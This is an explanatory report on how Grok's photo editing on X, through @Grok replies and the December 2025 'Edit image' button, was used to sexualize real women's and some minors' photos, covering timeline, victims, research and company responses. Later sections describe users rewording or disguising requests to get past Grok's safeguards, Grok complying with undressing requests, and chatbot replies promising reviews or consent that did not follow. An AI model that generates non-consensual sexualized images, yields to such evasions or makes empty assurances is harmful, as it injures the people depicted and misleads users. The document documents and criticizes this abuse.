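# Grok's "Edit image" button and the mass undressing of people's photos on X

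## How Grok came to edit photographs on X

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X had its chatbot, Grok, alter photographs of real women and some minors to show them in bikinis, underwear or less. Grok posted many of the results publicly, often directly beneath the original photograph. The New York Times estimated, in an article now in the hearing record of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), that Grok had publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women.

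X added an "Edit image" button to pictures in its feed days before the surge, and Digital Camera World's *The internet is calling out Grok for “nudifying” photos* credited the feature with sparking the trend. But users had been able to ask Grok for edits in public replies since about April 2025, and reporters had described the same abuse that May. The button's effect therefore has to be judged against what Grok could already do.

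### The companies and the chatbot

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, develops Grok, and X Corp. operates X, formerly Twitter. The fullest public account of how the two companies are related is in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which followed an investigation under PIPEDA, Canada's privacy law for businesses. Since March 28, 2025, both companies have belonged to X.AI Holdings Corp., each through a separate holding company. On February 2, 2026, a few weeks after the events, Musk's rocket company SpaceX became the direct parent of X.AI Holdings.

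The company was still called xAI during the winter of the undressing trend. It became SpaceXAI in July 2026 (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). In October, Musk said it would become SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for a shift toward the term "Super Intelligence" (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*).

xAI released Grok in November 2023. At its core is a large language model, a system that learns from vast amounts of text to produce plausible answers to almost any question, and xAI has joined to it other models that handle images, audio and video. The company sold it partly on its looseness. Newcombe, in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect*, recalls xAI's boast that Grok would take on "spicy questions" that most other chatbots turn down.

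People use the name Grok for both the models and the chatbot, which causes some confusion. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), a study from Brown University, separates the model that generates a picture from the interface (the website, app or account) where a person requests it. One model can have several interfaces, as Grok does with three, and closing one leaves the others open.

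The most visible is @Grok, an X account that xAI operates. When a user tags it in a post or a reply, it answers in the same thread. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that "in many ways" the account is like any other on X. If the thread is public, the picture is too, and the person in the original photograph may find the altered version among the replies to her own post. X Corp. also provides Grok on X, a built-in chat function, to anyone with an X account. Standalone Grok is a separate website and app that xAI runs. It requires an xAI account, which users can link to their X login. With Grok on X and standalone Grok, nobody else sees the result unless the user shares a link to it or posts the picture somewhere.

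@Grok publishes a picture as soon as it makes it, while on the other two routes the user has to decide separately to publish. Researchers can therefore collect what @Grok posts in public threads, but not what users make in private sessions. xAI itself seems to have known little about those sessions. When the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada asked for a breakdown of the harmful images Grok had made, xAI answered that it had no reliable way to produce one for standalone Grok. The Edit image button sent users to standalone Grok, so the resulting images were private until users chose to publish them.

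The audiences differ in size as well, at least in Canada. X Corp. reported about 8.8 million daily users there in April 2025, and xAI reported about 1.3 million in February 2026. (Both figures count "monetizable" users, and the dates are ten months apart, but the gap is wide enough to survive that.)

### Undressing and the words for it

Undressing, or nudifying, means using AI to alter a photograph of a real person so that they appear naked or in much less clothing. The resulting image is one kind of deepfake. The privacy commissioner adopts the Canadian Digital Regulators Forum's definition of deepfakes as synthetic media "digitally altered or generated by AI, to depict real or fictional people or things", which includes many harmless pictures. Non-consensual intimate imagery means nude or sexual images of a person, whether photographed or AI-generated, that are made or shared without that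 person's consent. Child sexual abuse material, or CSAM, is sexual imagery of a minor, though its exact legal definition varies by country. Ding and colleagues explain that activists object to the older phrase "deepfake pornography" because "pornography" implies consent that the people shown never gave. "Child pornography" has gone out of use for a similar reason, since children cannot consent.

A picture of a clothed woman edited into a bikini doesn't fit neatly into these categories. It shows no nudity, and she might have willingly posted a beach photo of herself, but she didn't choose this one. Researchers who count "sexualized" images have not all classified such pictures the same way.

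People were using AI to make fake nude pictures of others before Grok existed. Ding and colleagues begin their history of the practice in December 2017, when Reddit users ran a face-swapping model to make nude pictures of female celebrities. An app called DeepNude followed by 2019 and gained more than 95,000 active users. It could not produce images of men because its makers had trained it only on pictures of women. By September 2023, a group of 34 nudifying services was drawing over 24 million unique visitors in a month, according to a count by the research firm Graphika that the Brown study cites. A user needed only a few minutes and an ordinary picture, such as a yearbook photograph.

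Those services made the picture but left the user to find somewhere to post it. Ding and colleagues, who map the technologies behind this abuse, put the tools that create images and the channels that distribute them in separate categories, with different companies in each. @Grok did both, creating the images and posting them on X.

### From text prompts to other people's photographs

Grok could not make pictures until August 2024, when xAI connected it to Flux, an image model from an outside company, Black Forest Labs, and offered the feature to paying subscribers on X. Users described a scene in text, and Flux drew it.

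Grok had only a few limits on the images it would generate. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk touts uncensored AI images on X’s chatbot*, used it to make images of Barack Obama in a coffin and Joe Biden kneeling before Donald Trump, but it would not show Kamala Harris in handcuffs. Several attempts at a nude image of the singer Taylor Swift produced only a modest, clothed figure in "a professional setting". Critics at the time worried mostly about the coming US election. Goldman conceded that other freely available tools could make all of these pictures, but saw a danger in combining such a tool with one of the most powerful communication platforms in the world. Later events supported that argument, although the harm came to private individuals more than to candidates.

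In December 2024 xAI replaced Flux with its own model, Aurora. xAI's *Grok Image Generation Release* (2024) describes Aurora as autoregressive, meaning it builds a picture piece by piece, predicting each piece from those before it, much as a language model predicts the next word. xAI trained it on billions of examples of mixed text and images from the internet. Because Aurora takes in both, a user can include a photograph with a written request, and the model can "directly edit" it. The company advertised realistic portraits of people as a strength. It demonstrated editing with a cat redrawn in anime style and promised the function to X users "soon".

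Image editing put ordinary people at risk as well as famous ones. From text alone, a model can produce a convincing likeness only of someone whose face appeared often in its training data, which in practice means someone famous. Editing requires only one photograph of the person, and X holds photographs of millions of ordinary people.

Aurora at first ran in Grok on X and in standalone Grok, where results were private. In March 2025 xAI added image generation to the @Grok account, so users could tag it with a text description and get a picture in the thread. About a month later, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, users could also tell @Grok to edit images. A stranger could now reply to someone's photograph with an instruction, and the edited version could appear publicly below it. This was about eight months before the Edit image button was introduced.

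### The warning of May 2025

The abuse surfaced within weeks. On May 6, 2025, the technology news site 404 Media reported that users were replying to women's photographs by asking @Grok to remove the women's clothes, and that @Grok was answering in the thread with pictures of them in bikinis or lingerie. Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, had alerted the site. According to *Grok AI allegedly misused to ‘Remove Clothes’ from women’s photos on X* (Maiberg, 2025), in some cases the account posted a link to a Grok chat that would generate the image.

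Grok rejected requests for full nudity. In one exchange that Maiberg describes, it refused such a request on grounds of privacy and consent, after it had already edited the same photograph so that the woman seemed to be wearing only underwear. She had agreed to neither edit, so in practice Grok's limit depended on how much skin a picture showed, whatever reasons it gave.

Maiberg acknowledged that dedicated nudifying apps were usually more exploitative, since they would produce a full nude of anyone. But he called Grok's version "particularly bad" because the tool was so easy to reach and the altered image often appeared in reply to the woman's own post.

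The practice seems to have been small at this stage. Newcombe, summarizing the 404 Media story, mentions dozens of users and says it seems to have caught on first in Kenya. The Kenyan news site Citizen Digital called it a recent trend among Kenyans on X. The fact-checking organization Dubawa collected further cases from African users. In one, a woman posted a travel photograph on May 3, and @Grok altered it the next day at another user's request. Grok's replies were public, and another altered picture had drawn 121,700 views by May 24.

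One woman told Dubawa that the picture was bringing her insults and ruining her reputation. She reported the post containing the request, and X replied that it did not violate its policies. X suspended the requester's account but restored it within minutes. The woman blocked Grok before she felt able to post again. Dubawa argued that the edits did breach X's policy on non-consensual nudity, which lists putting a person's face onto someone else's nude body as a severe violation. The post may have survived review because a woman in a bra is not nude. X's reply also covered only the user's text request, not the picture, which came from an account that xAI operates.

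@Grok's behavior changed after the 404 Media report. According to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*, it answered similar requests on images posted after May 7 with "I can't help with that." It is unclear whether older photographs got the same protection, and Dubawa found the picture of the woman who had complained still online later in the month. Neither company seems to have explained the change to reporters at the time. The closest thing to an explanation was a reply @Grok generated when Phumzile Van Damme, a South African activist, asked it to account for itself. The reply described a gap in "our safeguards" and promised a policy review. It is weak evidence of what xAI did, because a chatbot can generate such a reply whether or not the company is reviewing anything.

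The episode shows that xAI could make @Grok refuse such requests, and that the company had been publicly alerted to the problem more than seven months before the surge. But refusing a request doesn't remove the model's ability to fulfill it, and the system can refuse only when it recognizes what the user is asking for.

President Trump signed the Take It Down Act in the same weeks, in May 2025. It bans publishing non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a report. The removal requirement took effect only in May 2026, as Ding and colleagues note, so it did not apply to X during the preceding winter.

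### Grok Imagine and "spicy" mode

In July 2025 xAI replaced Aurora with Grok Imagine, the model behind Grok's images when the trend began, and made it available through all three routes. Grok Imagine was better at preserving a person's face when editing a photograph. This is useful for restyling a family portrait, but it also makes a woman easier to identify in a picture that has been altered to undress her. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada treats a deepfake as the personal information of the person it appears to show, even though the body is invented.

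Grok Imagine was also the name of a new tool in the Grok app that made pictures from text and turned them into short videos. eWeek's *From Taylor to Scarlett* describes an early version for iPhone users on a $30 subscription, but Musk said the tool had produced more than 34 million images within two days. It had four video settings, Custom, Normal, Fun and Spicy, and Spicy drew nearly all the attention.

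"Spicy" permitted sexualized content and partial nudity, while the app blurred anything more explicit and marked it as "moderated", according to Tom's Guide's *Grok launches AI image generator with a NSFW 'spicy mode'*. It allowed this even for real people. In the test behind The Verge's *Grok’s ‘spicy’ video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes* (2025), the tool returned a topless video of Swift. The tester had not asked for nudity, a point Hawkinson (2025) led with in *Grok generating AI nudes of Taylor Swift without being prompted, report finds*. A year earlier, Goldman had repeatedly asked Grok for a nude image of Swift and got a clothed one each time. The two reporters tested different models, one for still images and the other for video, so the comparison is inexact, but the results strongly suggest that Grok's restrictions had loosened.

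On August 20, 2025, the Electronic Privacy Information Center announced that it had joined 13 other advocacy organizations in asking the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate xAI over the "spicy" mode (EPIC, 2025). According to their letter, xAI did not offer the mode for photographs that users uploaded, so as first released it gave no direct way to undress a stranger from her photo. The groups objected that the tool could still generate nude figures resembling particular people, which they thought especially harmful to celebrities and underage users. A woman whose face no model had learned was exposed through ordinary photo editing, which @Grok had been doing in public replies since the spring.

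## The "Edit image" button of December 2025

By December 2025, anyone on X could already get Grok to alter a stranger's photo by tagging the chatbot's account beneath it. Just before Christmas, xAI added an "Edit image" button to the pictures themselves, which was more prominent and required no public request. It worked on other people's pictures as well as the user's own.

### From the click to the finished picture

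On X's website, the button appeared when a user moved the mouse over a picture. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* reports that the icon was in the bottom right corner. Creative Bloq's *Controversial new AI image editor has artists deserting X again* reports that the same option was in the three-dot menu at the top of a post. In the phone app, users pressed and held the picture instead. 80 Level tried the feature for *Twitter/X Now Lets Anyone AI-Edit Your Images, And There's No Opting Out* (2025) and found it on every post with a still picture, both on the poster's own page and in the "For You" feed. Posts with videos or GIFs did not have it.

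Clicking the button opened the picture with a text box beneath it. The user typed a change, and Grok returned the altered picture in seconds. Another button, "Make video with Grok", turned a still picture into a six-second clip with sound, as the technology news site PiunikaWeb (2025) reported on December 25.

Accounts differ on where the edited image went. PiunikaWeb wrote that edits "get posted as replies", which would put them under the original picture, like @Grok's edits. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada says that clicking the button took the user from X to standalone Grok at grok.com, where Grok made the edit and the user could then download the result or post it on X.

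80 Level's test largely settles this. The editor had tabs for the written request, the resulting picture and further options, which included sharing the picture in a new post or as a reply to the original. PiunikaWeb therefore seems to have mistaken one option for the only one. The technology site Ars Technica looked at the same editing tools in January. Its article *X’s half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn’t block free image editing* also reported that edits made without a public request to Grok stayed out of the public feed.

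Anyone who published an edit this way would presumably have posted it from their own account. A researcher collecting pictures posted by @Grok would therefore have missed it, along with any edit that the user only downloaded. Neither company seems to have published a count of either kind.

### What the button changed

Even the name "Edit image" was not new. Users had spotted an "Edit Image" button on X and in Grok's iPhone app earlier in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Grok 3 adds deeper search and AI image editing capabilities*, but that button was for pictures they had uploaded to Grok.

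X's phone app let users edit other people's pictures months before the website added its button. Roboin, a technology blog that follows changes to X, reported in *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people's images with Grok* (2025) that the app had offered the option since at least April 2025, in the menu that opens when a user presses and holds a picture. @Grok began editing photographs in threads at about the same time. PiunikaWeb presented the long press as part of the December launch, but Roboin had evidently noticed it months before, and its account is more specific. Few people would have found the option in that menu. The website's button appeared whenever the mouse crossed a picture, and Roboin expected that more people might use it.

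The button therefore made AI editing more visible and easier to do. PetaPixel, Creative Bloq, 80 Level and PiunikaWeb all conceded that anyone could already save a picture from the internet and alter it with another AI tool. PiunikaWeb argued that X was now "actively encouraging" people to edit without consent. That argument has some merit, because a button on every picture also reaches people who had no plan to alter one, while someone who saves a photograph and uploads it to another website has already decided what to do with it.

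The button also kept both the editing and the sharing of images on X, close to its audience. Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's SpaceX over Grok in November 2026. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) stresses that a stranger could take a photo from someone's post, sexualize it and circulate it on the same platform. The button did allow this, but @Grok had allowed it too since the spring.

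Grok's image features may have become free at the same time as the button appeared. The law firm Berger Montague sued xAI in January 2026 on behalf of an unnamed woman in South Carolina. The firm's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) alleges that Grok's image features on X were limited to paying subscribers until December 24, when they opened to everyone. Free users could then make a limited number of pictures a day until January 8. If so, the effect of the button is hard to separate from the effect of free access, which would also have applied to @Grok and could have increased the number of public replies even if nobody used the button.

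But this is an allegation, and the complaint's chronology is unreliable. It dates editing by tagging @Grok to August 2024 in one place and December 2025 in another, while the Canadian commissioner puts it at about April 2025. The commissioner's timeline doesn't include an opening to free users in December. Free access is still a possible rival explanation for the surge, but there is little evidence for it so far.

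### Dating the launch

xAI rolled out the button on December 23 and 24, according to the Canadian commissioner, and users' own posts bear this out. Creative Bloq reproduced several complaints about the feature from December 24.

Some sources give two later dates. December 26 is the date of Roboin's article about the website's button, which PiunikaWeb had described a day earlier. December 29 comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that researches online hate and disinformation. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* gives it as the day X presented users with the feature. The security news site Red Hot Cyber says Musk announced one-click editing that day, but he had promoted the feature on December 25. December 29 is also the first day of the period from which the Center sampled Grok's pictures, so the start of the study period may have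 been confused with the launch of the feature.

Those few days matter in judging whether the button caused the flood of pictures at New Year. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that interest in Grok's editing "exploded" on December 31, the day Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini. Users had had the button for a week by then. Had it arrived on December 29, the flood would have followed almost at once, but even a week is too short to rule out the button as a cause. Some of the abuse came before Musk's picture, since both companies told the Canadian commissioner that they had begun investigating it on December 28.

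Early news reports mostly inferred from the timing that the button had caused the mass undressing. Fatimah (2026) wrote in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, for the German broadcaster DW, that complaints poured in after the "edit image" button appeared. Ynetnews' *Grok can put a bikini on anything* said the hover icon and its text box had "sparked a wave" of undressed pictures. But the only count in Fatimah's article, made by the news agency Reuters, covers public requests to Grok, which people could make without the button.

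### On for everyone

X switched the feature on for every account and offered no setting to turn the button off. It did not ask the person who had posted a picture for permission or notify them when someone edited it. According to PiunikaWeb, watermarks, the faint names or logos that many artists print across their work, gave no protection.

The missing notice made use of the button harder to detect than a public request to @Grok, which appeared in the thread with the name of the user who made it. Someone could use the button on a woman's photograph and keep the result without her knowing.

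Roboin considered whether people had agreed to all this when they joined X. The site's terms of service give X a license to "adapt, modify, publish" whatever users post, along with the right to pass that license on to others. X needs such a clause so that users can repost one another's posts or embed them on other websites. Roboin reasoned that it might also cover edits with Grok, in which case everyone who posts a picture has indirectly permitted them, though the blog still advised readers to leave other people's pictures alone. (Some users also believed that X's new terms would stop them from keeping their posts out of AI training. Roboin called this untrue, and pointed out that the terms, which took effect only on January 15, 2026, were unrelated to the button.)

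At most, that argument covers the person who posted the picture. Someone who appears in a friend's vacation photo has granted X nothing, and may not even have an account. The Canadian commissioner similarly pointed out that people may not have posted the images of themselves that others altered. X Corp. and xAI both told the commissioner that they had no process for obtaining the consent of people shown in deepfakes, for any of the three ways to access Grok. They considered this mainly the responsibility of the user who made the request.

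### Musk's post and the artists' protest

On Christmas Day, Musk wrote "Try Grok image edit and video edit" above a video from an X account called XFreeze. In the video, a user adds two children to a photograph of a couple. The example is harmless, but it shows that Musk was promoting the button as a tool for changing pictures of people. PiunikaWeb found the replies divided between users enjoying quick edits and artists begging for a way to opt out.

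The protest had begun the day before. It came mostly from artists, who used X to show their art and find work, and many announced that they would stop posting pictures there. The best known was Boichi, who drew the manga series *Dr. Stone*. In a statement reproduced in Niche Gamer's *X adds Grok-powered AI image editor*, Boichi paused publishing comics and illustrations on X and moved them to Instagram, but stayed on X for news and conversation. Boichi wrote, "I do not fear AI," and objected to the use of the work without consent or proper compensation. Another artist, Ironlily, chose to stay because she had found an audience for her art on X.

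Digital Camera World also reported that artists were withdrawing their work. They complained mainly about ownership, and Creative Bloq thought big companies might join them because film studios had fiercely opposed OpenAI's video app Sora. Creative Bloq also suggested that a cynic might see the holiday launch as a way to gain a few days before the cease-and-desist letters arrived.

Some users warned of a different danger. One wrote on December 24 that the feature put "every Twitter user at risk", since anyone could now alter a family photo, past or present. Another user urged people in capital letters that same day not to post real-life pictures, for their own safety. Both wrote a week before the surge, and neither had special knowledge of Grok.

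### Workarounds

Users first looked in X's privacy settings for a way to stop others from editing their posts. The artist Jeff Treves thought he had found one, but the options only kept his posts out of AI training. A rumor also spread that turning off "Allow X to customize your experience with Grok" would remove the button, but Roboin's *How to prevent your images from being edited with Grok* (2025) reported that it did not.

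Artists also had two programs, Glaze and Nightshade, that subtly alter a picture to spoil it for AI training. 80 Level found that Grok edited treated pictures as easily as any others. According to PiunikaWeb, this is because the tools work against systems that learn from a large set of images, whereas Grok was altering a single picture.

Saving artwork as a GIF, the old format for short, silent animations, did work, up to a point. X left the button off GIFs, so several outlets passed on the advice to use that format. 80 Level found that converting a picture was not enough, because X recognized a GIF with a single frame as a still image and made it editable. The artist had to put several identical copies into one file so that X would treat it as an animation. This severely reduced the image quality. 80 Level compared it to reducing a sharp 4K picture to 144p, the resolution of a very poor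 video stream, and Roboin added that viewers could no longer zoom in on the details.

Others turned their drawings into motionless video clips, or posted them on another site and linked to them from X. The linked pictures appeared on X as previews without the button. Some deleted their old work. Roboin also suggested asking people in one's profile not to edit the pictures.

These measures only made editing less convenient, because a viewer could still take a screenshot and give it to Grok or any other AI tool. Only the person who had posted the picture could use them. Someone who appeared in another person's photograph could only ask for its removal.

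In March 2026, users of X's iPhone app began to notice a switch in the menu for uploading pictures and videos that was meant to block Grok from modifying the upload. Neither company announced it. Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos* (2026) gave X some credit for putting the switch where people would see it, but called it a "token gesture". Dataconomy's *You can now stop Grok from editing your photos on X* (2026), citing The Verge, also explained that the switch only stopped people from tagging Grok in a reply to request an edit. The artists had asked for a way to turn off the "Edit image" button, which the switch did not provide.

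## Requests to @Grok under other people's photos

Most of the altered pictures that women complained about at New Year were made by tagging @Grok in a reply, a method older than the new Edit image button. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that the problem arose "primarily" on X through the @Grok account.

### From an ordinary photo to an altered one

Julie Yukari, a 31-year-old musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photo on X just before midnight on New Year's Eve. Her fiancé had taken it of her in a red dress, in bed with her black cat. The next day, she saw notifications that strangers were asking Grok to strip her down to a bikini. She thought little of it because she assumed the chatbot would refuse, which she called "naive" in Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026). Grok complied, and pictures of her nearly naked were soon circulating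 on X.

In an exchange like this, a stranger replies to a woman's photo with a short instruction tagging @Grok, and @Grok replies with the altered picture. The stranger doesn't have to save or upload the photo, because Grok takes it from the thread. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European nonprofit AI Forensics, found that 95% of the mentions of @Grok in its sample were replies to other people's posts.

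Users could reply again to ask for further edits. Daisy Dixon, a philosophy lecturer at Cardiff University, first noticed altered pictures of herself in December, made from photographs she had posted in gym clothes and a bikini. In AFP's *UK woman felt 'violated, assaulted' by deepfake Grok images* (2026), she recalls that the first edits were tame, changing her hair or makeup. Later ones put her in a thong, enlarged her hips and gave her sexual poses. She found many of them in the comments on her own page. Although Dixon had chosen to show herself in a bikini, she called the edits an "assault", since somebody else had decided what her body would look like and do.

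A woman could become a target without posting a photograph in the thread. Jess Davies, a campaigner who has made a BBC documentary about explicit deepfakes, criticized the trend on X on New Year's Day. A man replied with a screenshot of her profile picture and tagged @Grok. Davies (2026), in *Grok deepfakes*, writes that the result appeared within two minutes. Grok had invented a whole body to go with her face, naked except for a transparent covering. BOOM's *Look What You Made Me Do (Cover by Grok xAI)* describes another woman who had only ever uploaded one photograph to X, her profile picture, and a user had Grok sexualize it. Keeping photographs off X gave incomplete protection, since some users brought in pictures from outside the site, according to a report cited in PetaPixel's *Sickening Photo Trend on X Sees Women’s Clothing Being Removed by Grok*.

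### Four steps in one

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), a study from Delft University of Technology, contrasts these requests with the four steps it used to take to make and spread a sexual fake of a real person. The abuser had to find a capable tool, typically a nudifying app or website, and then obtain a photograph of the target and upload it. The tool generated the fake in private, and the abuser then had to publish it somewhere else. Each step took some effort or skill, and there was a gap between making the picture and spreading it.

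@Grok combined all four in one public act. The tool was already on X, and the photograph was either there too or attached to the request. Generating the picture also published it, usually to the people most likely to know the woman. Sameer P, who runs a helpline for victims of online abuse at India's RATI Foundation, had noticed the same change in the cases that reached him. He told the Indian news site The Quint that abusers used to make such images outside a platform and then upload them, whereas "now you can generate it within the platform, in a split second."

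Both methods appeared in the thread under Davies's post. One man used @Grok, while another posted three deepfakes that he had made from her profile picture with a different app, and these were more sexually explicit than Grok's. People could already make such images with other apps and post them on X, but @Grok reduced the effort to writing a single sentence.

Because Grok published the picture automatically, the harm also differed from that of a private tool, whose user might make a fake and never show it to anyone. Paul Bouchaud, the lead researcher at AI Forensics, told AFP that public posting carries a "higher risk of direct harassment" than private nudifying apps. Imran Ahmed, who heads the Center for Countering Digital Hate, similarly said in the article in the U.S. House of Representatives record that earlier nudifying tools never had Grok's distribution or its integration into a large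 platform.

xAI was aware that the account combined two functions, but did not think this created a new risk. It told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it had not assessed @Grok's effect on privacy separately, because the account only gave users another way to reach two existing services "simultaneously". Those services were generating content and posting it on X. The commissioner disagreed, on the ground that @Grok showed each picture to everyone with access to the thread.

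The Edit image button was a smaller change than @Grok when measured against the Delft researchers' four steps. Both saved users from having to find a tool and upload a photo, but the button left publishing the image as a separate step, which @Grok had eliminated in the spring of 2025.

Having to ask in public seems to have done little to discourage people, although each request appeared under the user's own account name. Davies says that most of the abusers she saw used anonymous accounts. Reuters found that most of the requests it had counted on January 2 disappeared from X within 90 minutes.

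### How users taught one another

Nana Mgbechikwere Nwachukwu, a PhD researcher at Trinity College Dublin, collected posts from the trend as it unfolded. Her *TfGBV-Grok Dataset* (2026) contains 565 of them ("TfGBV" stands for technology-facilitated gender-based violence). She classified 481 as coming from people asking Grok for abusive images, 48 from people sharing methods, and seven from people reporting that someone's pictures had been targeted. The rest were complaints, commentary and a few harmless uses of Grok.

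Nwachukwu also sorted the posts by type of harm. In 418 posts, or 74% of the total, the user directly asked Grok to remove or replace somebody's clothing. She treats these as requests for intimate images of real people, mostly women, without their consent. Two records in the collection concern minors.

The three-quarters share doesn't apply to all requests to @Grok, because Nwachukwu built the collection to document abuse, and a collection made for that purpose will contain mostly undressing requests. She drew on publicly visible posts, but her description of the dataset doesn't explain how she found or selected them. She calls it a work in progress that may contain errors, and the types of harm she lists add up to only 515 posts. The dataset records what people asked for but not whether Grok did it. It is useful for studying in detail how abusers wrote and what they told one another.

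Of the 48 posts that shared methods, 42 explained how to get undressed pictures and six explained how to change the shape of a woman's body. Eight other posts contained requests written as structured, code-like text, which Nwachukwu classes as attacks meant to bypass Grok's safeguards. The Quint also found users trading successful requests on Reddit and Discord. When Grok began to block some of these requests, members of a Reddit forum about the chatbot discussed how to reword them.

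Many people probably didn't need to be taught how to make these requests, because a successful exchange with @Grok displayed the picture directly below the words that had produced it. Anyone who came across the thread could copy the request and use it on someone else. The Quint's reporters thought that screenshots of successful attempts had led curious people to imitate them. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd*, a study of abusive requests, found dozens that were nearly identical and looked copied and pasted. The button could not spread the practice in this way, because other users couldn't see the instruction and saw the picture only if someone posted it.

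The imitation began before xAI introduced the button. The Quint searched X for the start of the trend and found a request that Grok had fulfilled on December 17, about a week before the launch. Requests increased on December 27, and by December 30 Grok had received hundreds. The button did not give users the idea, though it could have increased the number of replies by drawing more attention to Grok's editing.

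### What happened when women objected

Yukari protested on X about what users had done to her photograph. Many copycats responded by asking Grok for even more explicit pictures. She told Reuters that she began the year wanting to hide, and felt shame "for a body that is not even mine".

The British journalist Samantha Smith posted a screenshot in which an anonymous user had asked Grok to remove her clothes and put her in a bikini, and asked how this could be legal. Other women replied that it had happened to them too. Other users then asked Grok to make more images of her, according to Dawn's *Grok AI being used to ‘digitally remove women’s clothing’* (2026), which carries Smith's account to the BBC. She said she felt "dehumanised". The body was not hers, but the picture looked like her, and she found it as violating as if someone had posted a real nude of her.

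Anyone could tag @Grok under a post on X, including a public complaint. Davies became a target only after she spoke up for the women who were already being targeted, and she took the picture as a warning to others who might speak up. She had researched explicit deepfakes for five years and seen hundreds of them, but she writes that nothing had prepared her for watching strangers do this to her "in real time".

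X often did not act when women reported the pictures. The woman in BOOM's report deactivated her profile, opened another, and used her husband's account to plead with the man who had requested the image. X told her that the image broke no safety guidelines. It stayed up, and the man kept his account. Dubawa had described a similar answer from X in May 2025, but that complaint was about the text of the request.

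X handled such reports poorly even before Grok could edit photographs. Fontana and colleagues cite an experiment by Qiwei and colleagues, published in 2024, in which intimate images were reported to X. X removed none within three weeks when the reports were for non-consensual sexual content, but it quickly removed images after copyright complaints. A woman who reports an AI-generated picture of herself may not hold the copyright she would need for the faster route.

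The best-documented complaint comes from Ashley St. Clair, a conservative influencer who has a child with Musk. Users turned photos from her X profile into sexualized pictures, some of which, she says, showed her as a minor. One showed her almost naked, with her toddler's backpack in the background. St. Clair, who is Jewish, also says Grok put her in a bikini covered with swastikas.

When she reported the pictures, X first replied that they did not violate its policies, according to North State Journal's *Mother of Musk’s child sues AI company over sexual deepfake images* (2026). In her lawsuit against xAI, filed in January 2026, she says that some remained online for up to seven days after she reported them, according to Engadget's *The mother of one of Elon Musk's children is suing xAI*. The Take It Down Act's 48-hour limit would have ruled out such a delay, but it was not yet in force.

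According to St. Clair's suit, Grok also promised not to use or alter her images again "without explicit consent", TheWrap reports in *Ashley St. Clair Sues Ex Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok-Generated Sexual Images*. More pictures followed. If the promise came only from the chatbot, it was no more reliable than the policy review that @Grok had announced in May 2025.

In *Why Ashley St. Clair, MAGA influencer and Elon Musk’s ex, is taking...*, Nolan (2026) reports St. Clair's account that users targeted her more as she spoke out more. She also lost her verified status and her share of X's advertising revenue, which her suit alleges was retaliation by the company. Musk's company countersued almost at once, arguing that X's terms of service required her to bring any dispute in Texas. St. Clair replied that the terms didn't apply because she was suing over pictures others had made of her, not over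 her own use of X. When the Associated Press asked about her claims, xAI answered only "Legacy Media Lies".

Few of the women had St. Clair's means to go to court, and some saw little point in going to the police. Evie Smith, a 21-year-old British photographer, told LADbible in June 2025, months before the button existed, that people had misused Grok against her. Some years earlier she had reported rape and death threats to the police, who told her that they came from an anonymous account. Partly because of that, she decided to deal with Grok's pictures on her own. The pictures had tailed off by the time she spoke to LADbible, but people had found other ways to use Grok to make her uncomfortable. She did not intend to give up social media.

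### Plain requests and disguised ones

X Corp. and xAI blamed "adversarial users" for the abuse. They told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that these users began getting around Grok's protections in the days after the button's launch, as more people used the feature. The companies said the users chose innocent-sounding words to make @Grok produce explicit images of identifiable people. This account leaves the button's role unclear, because it dates the abuse from the button's launch but describes requests made to @Grok.

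AI Forensics concluded the opposite, based on the requests and pictures it had collected between December 25 and January 1. Its brief states that users "did not need to circumvent the system" because Grok responded to simple requests.

During a ten-minute period on January 2, Reuters counted 102 public attempts to have Grok put people in bikinis. Most of the targets were young women. Grok complied fully in at least 21 cases and partly in seven more, sometimes by stripping a woman to her underwear but going no further. The other 74 may include refusals, requests that Grok never answered and pictures that had already disappeared.

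There is also good evidence that some users disguised what they wanted. Nwachukwu's 48 posts sharing methods are one sign of this. Fontana and colleagues cite Lefkowitz's (2026) audit of 43 incidents, which identified substitute words that users had adopted to evade the safeguards. Davies also believed that the man who targeted her "understood the loopholes".

The disagreement is partly because the companies were speaking of explicit images, while AI Forensics examined a sample full of people in bikinis and underwear. xAI's rules forbade showing real people "in a pornographic manner", which might not cover a woman in a bikini. Users had no safeguard to get around when they asked for a bikini, though they had more reason to word their requests carefully if they wanted near-nudity. Even then, the limits were loose. Nwachukwu told The Quint that a model might misclassify a change of clothes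 as a routine edit, but that Grok had also enlarged women's breasts and turned women around to show them from behind when users explicitly asked for this. Grok did refuse some requests, including one to place Dixon in a scene of sexual violence.

Timing explains some of the rest. On January 6, Copyleaks, which makes tools for detecting AI content, reported in its *Follow-Up* (2026) that X seemed to be limiting certain requests and that users were turning to modified or indirect wording. Users have a reason to disguise their requests once plain ones stop working, so the companies' explanation fits these later requests better than those of late December, when AI Forensics was collecting its sample.

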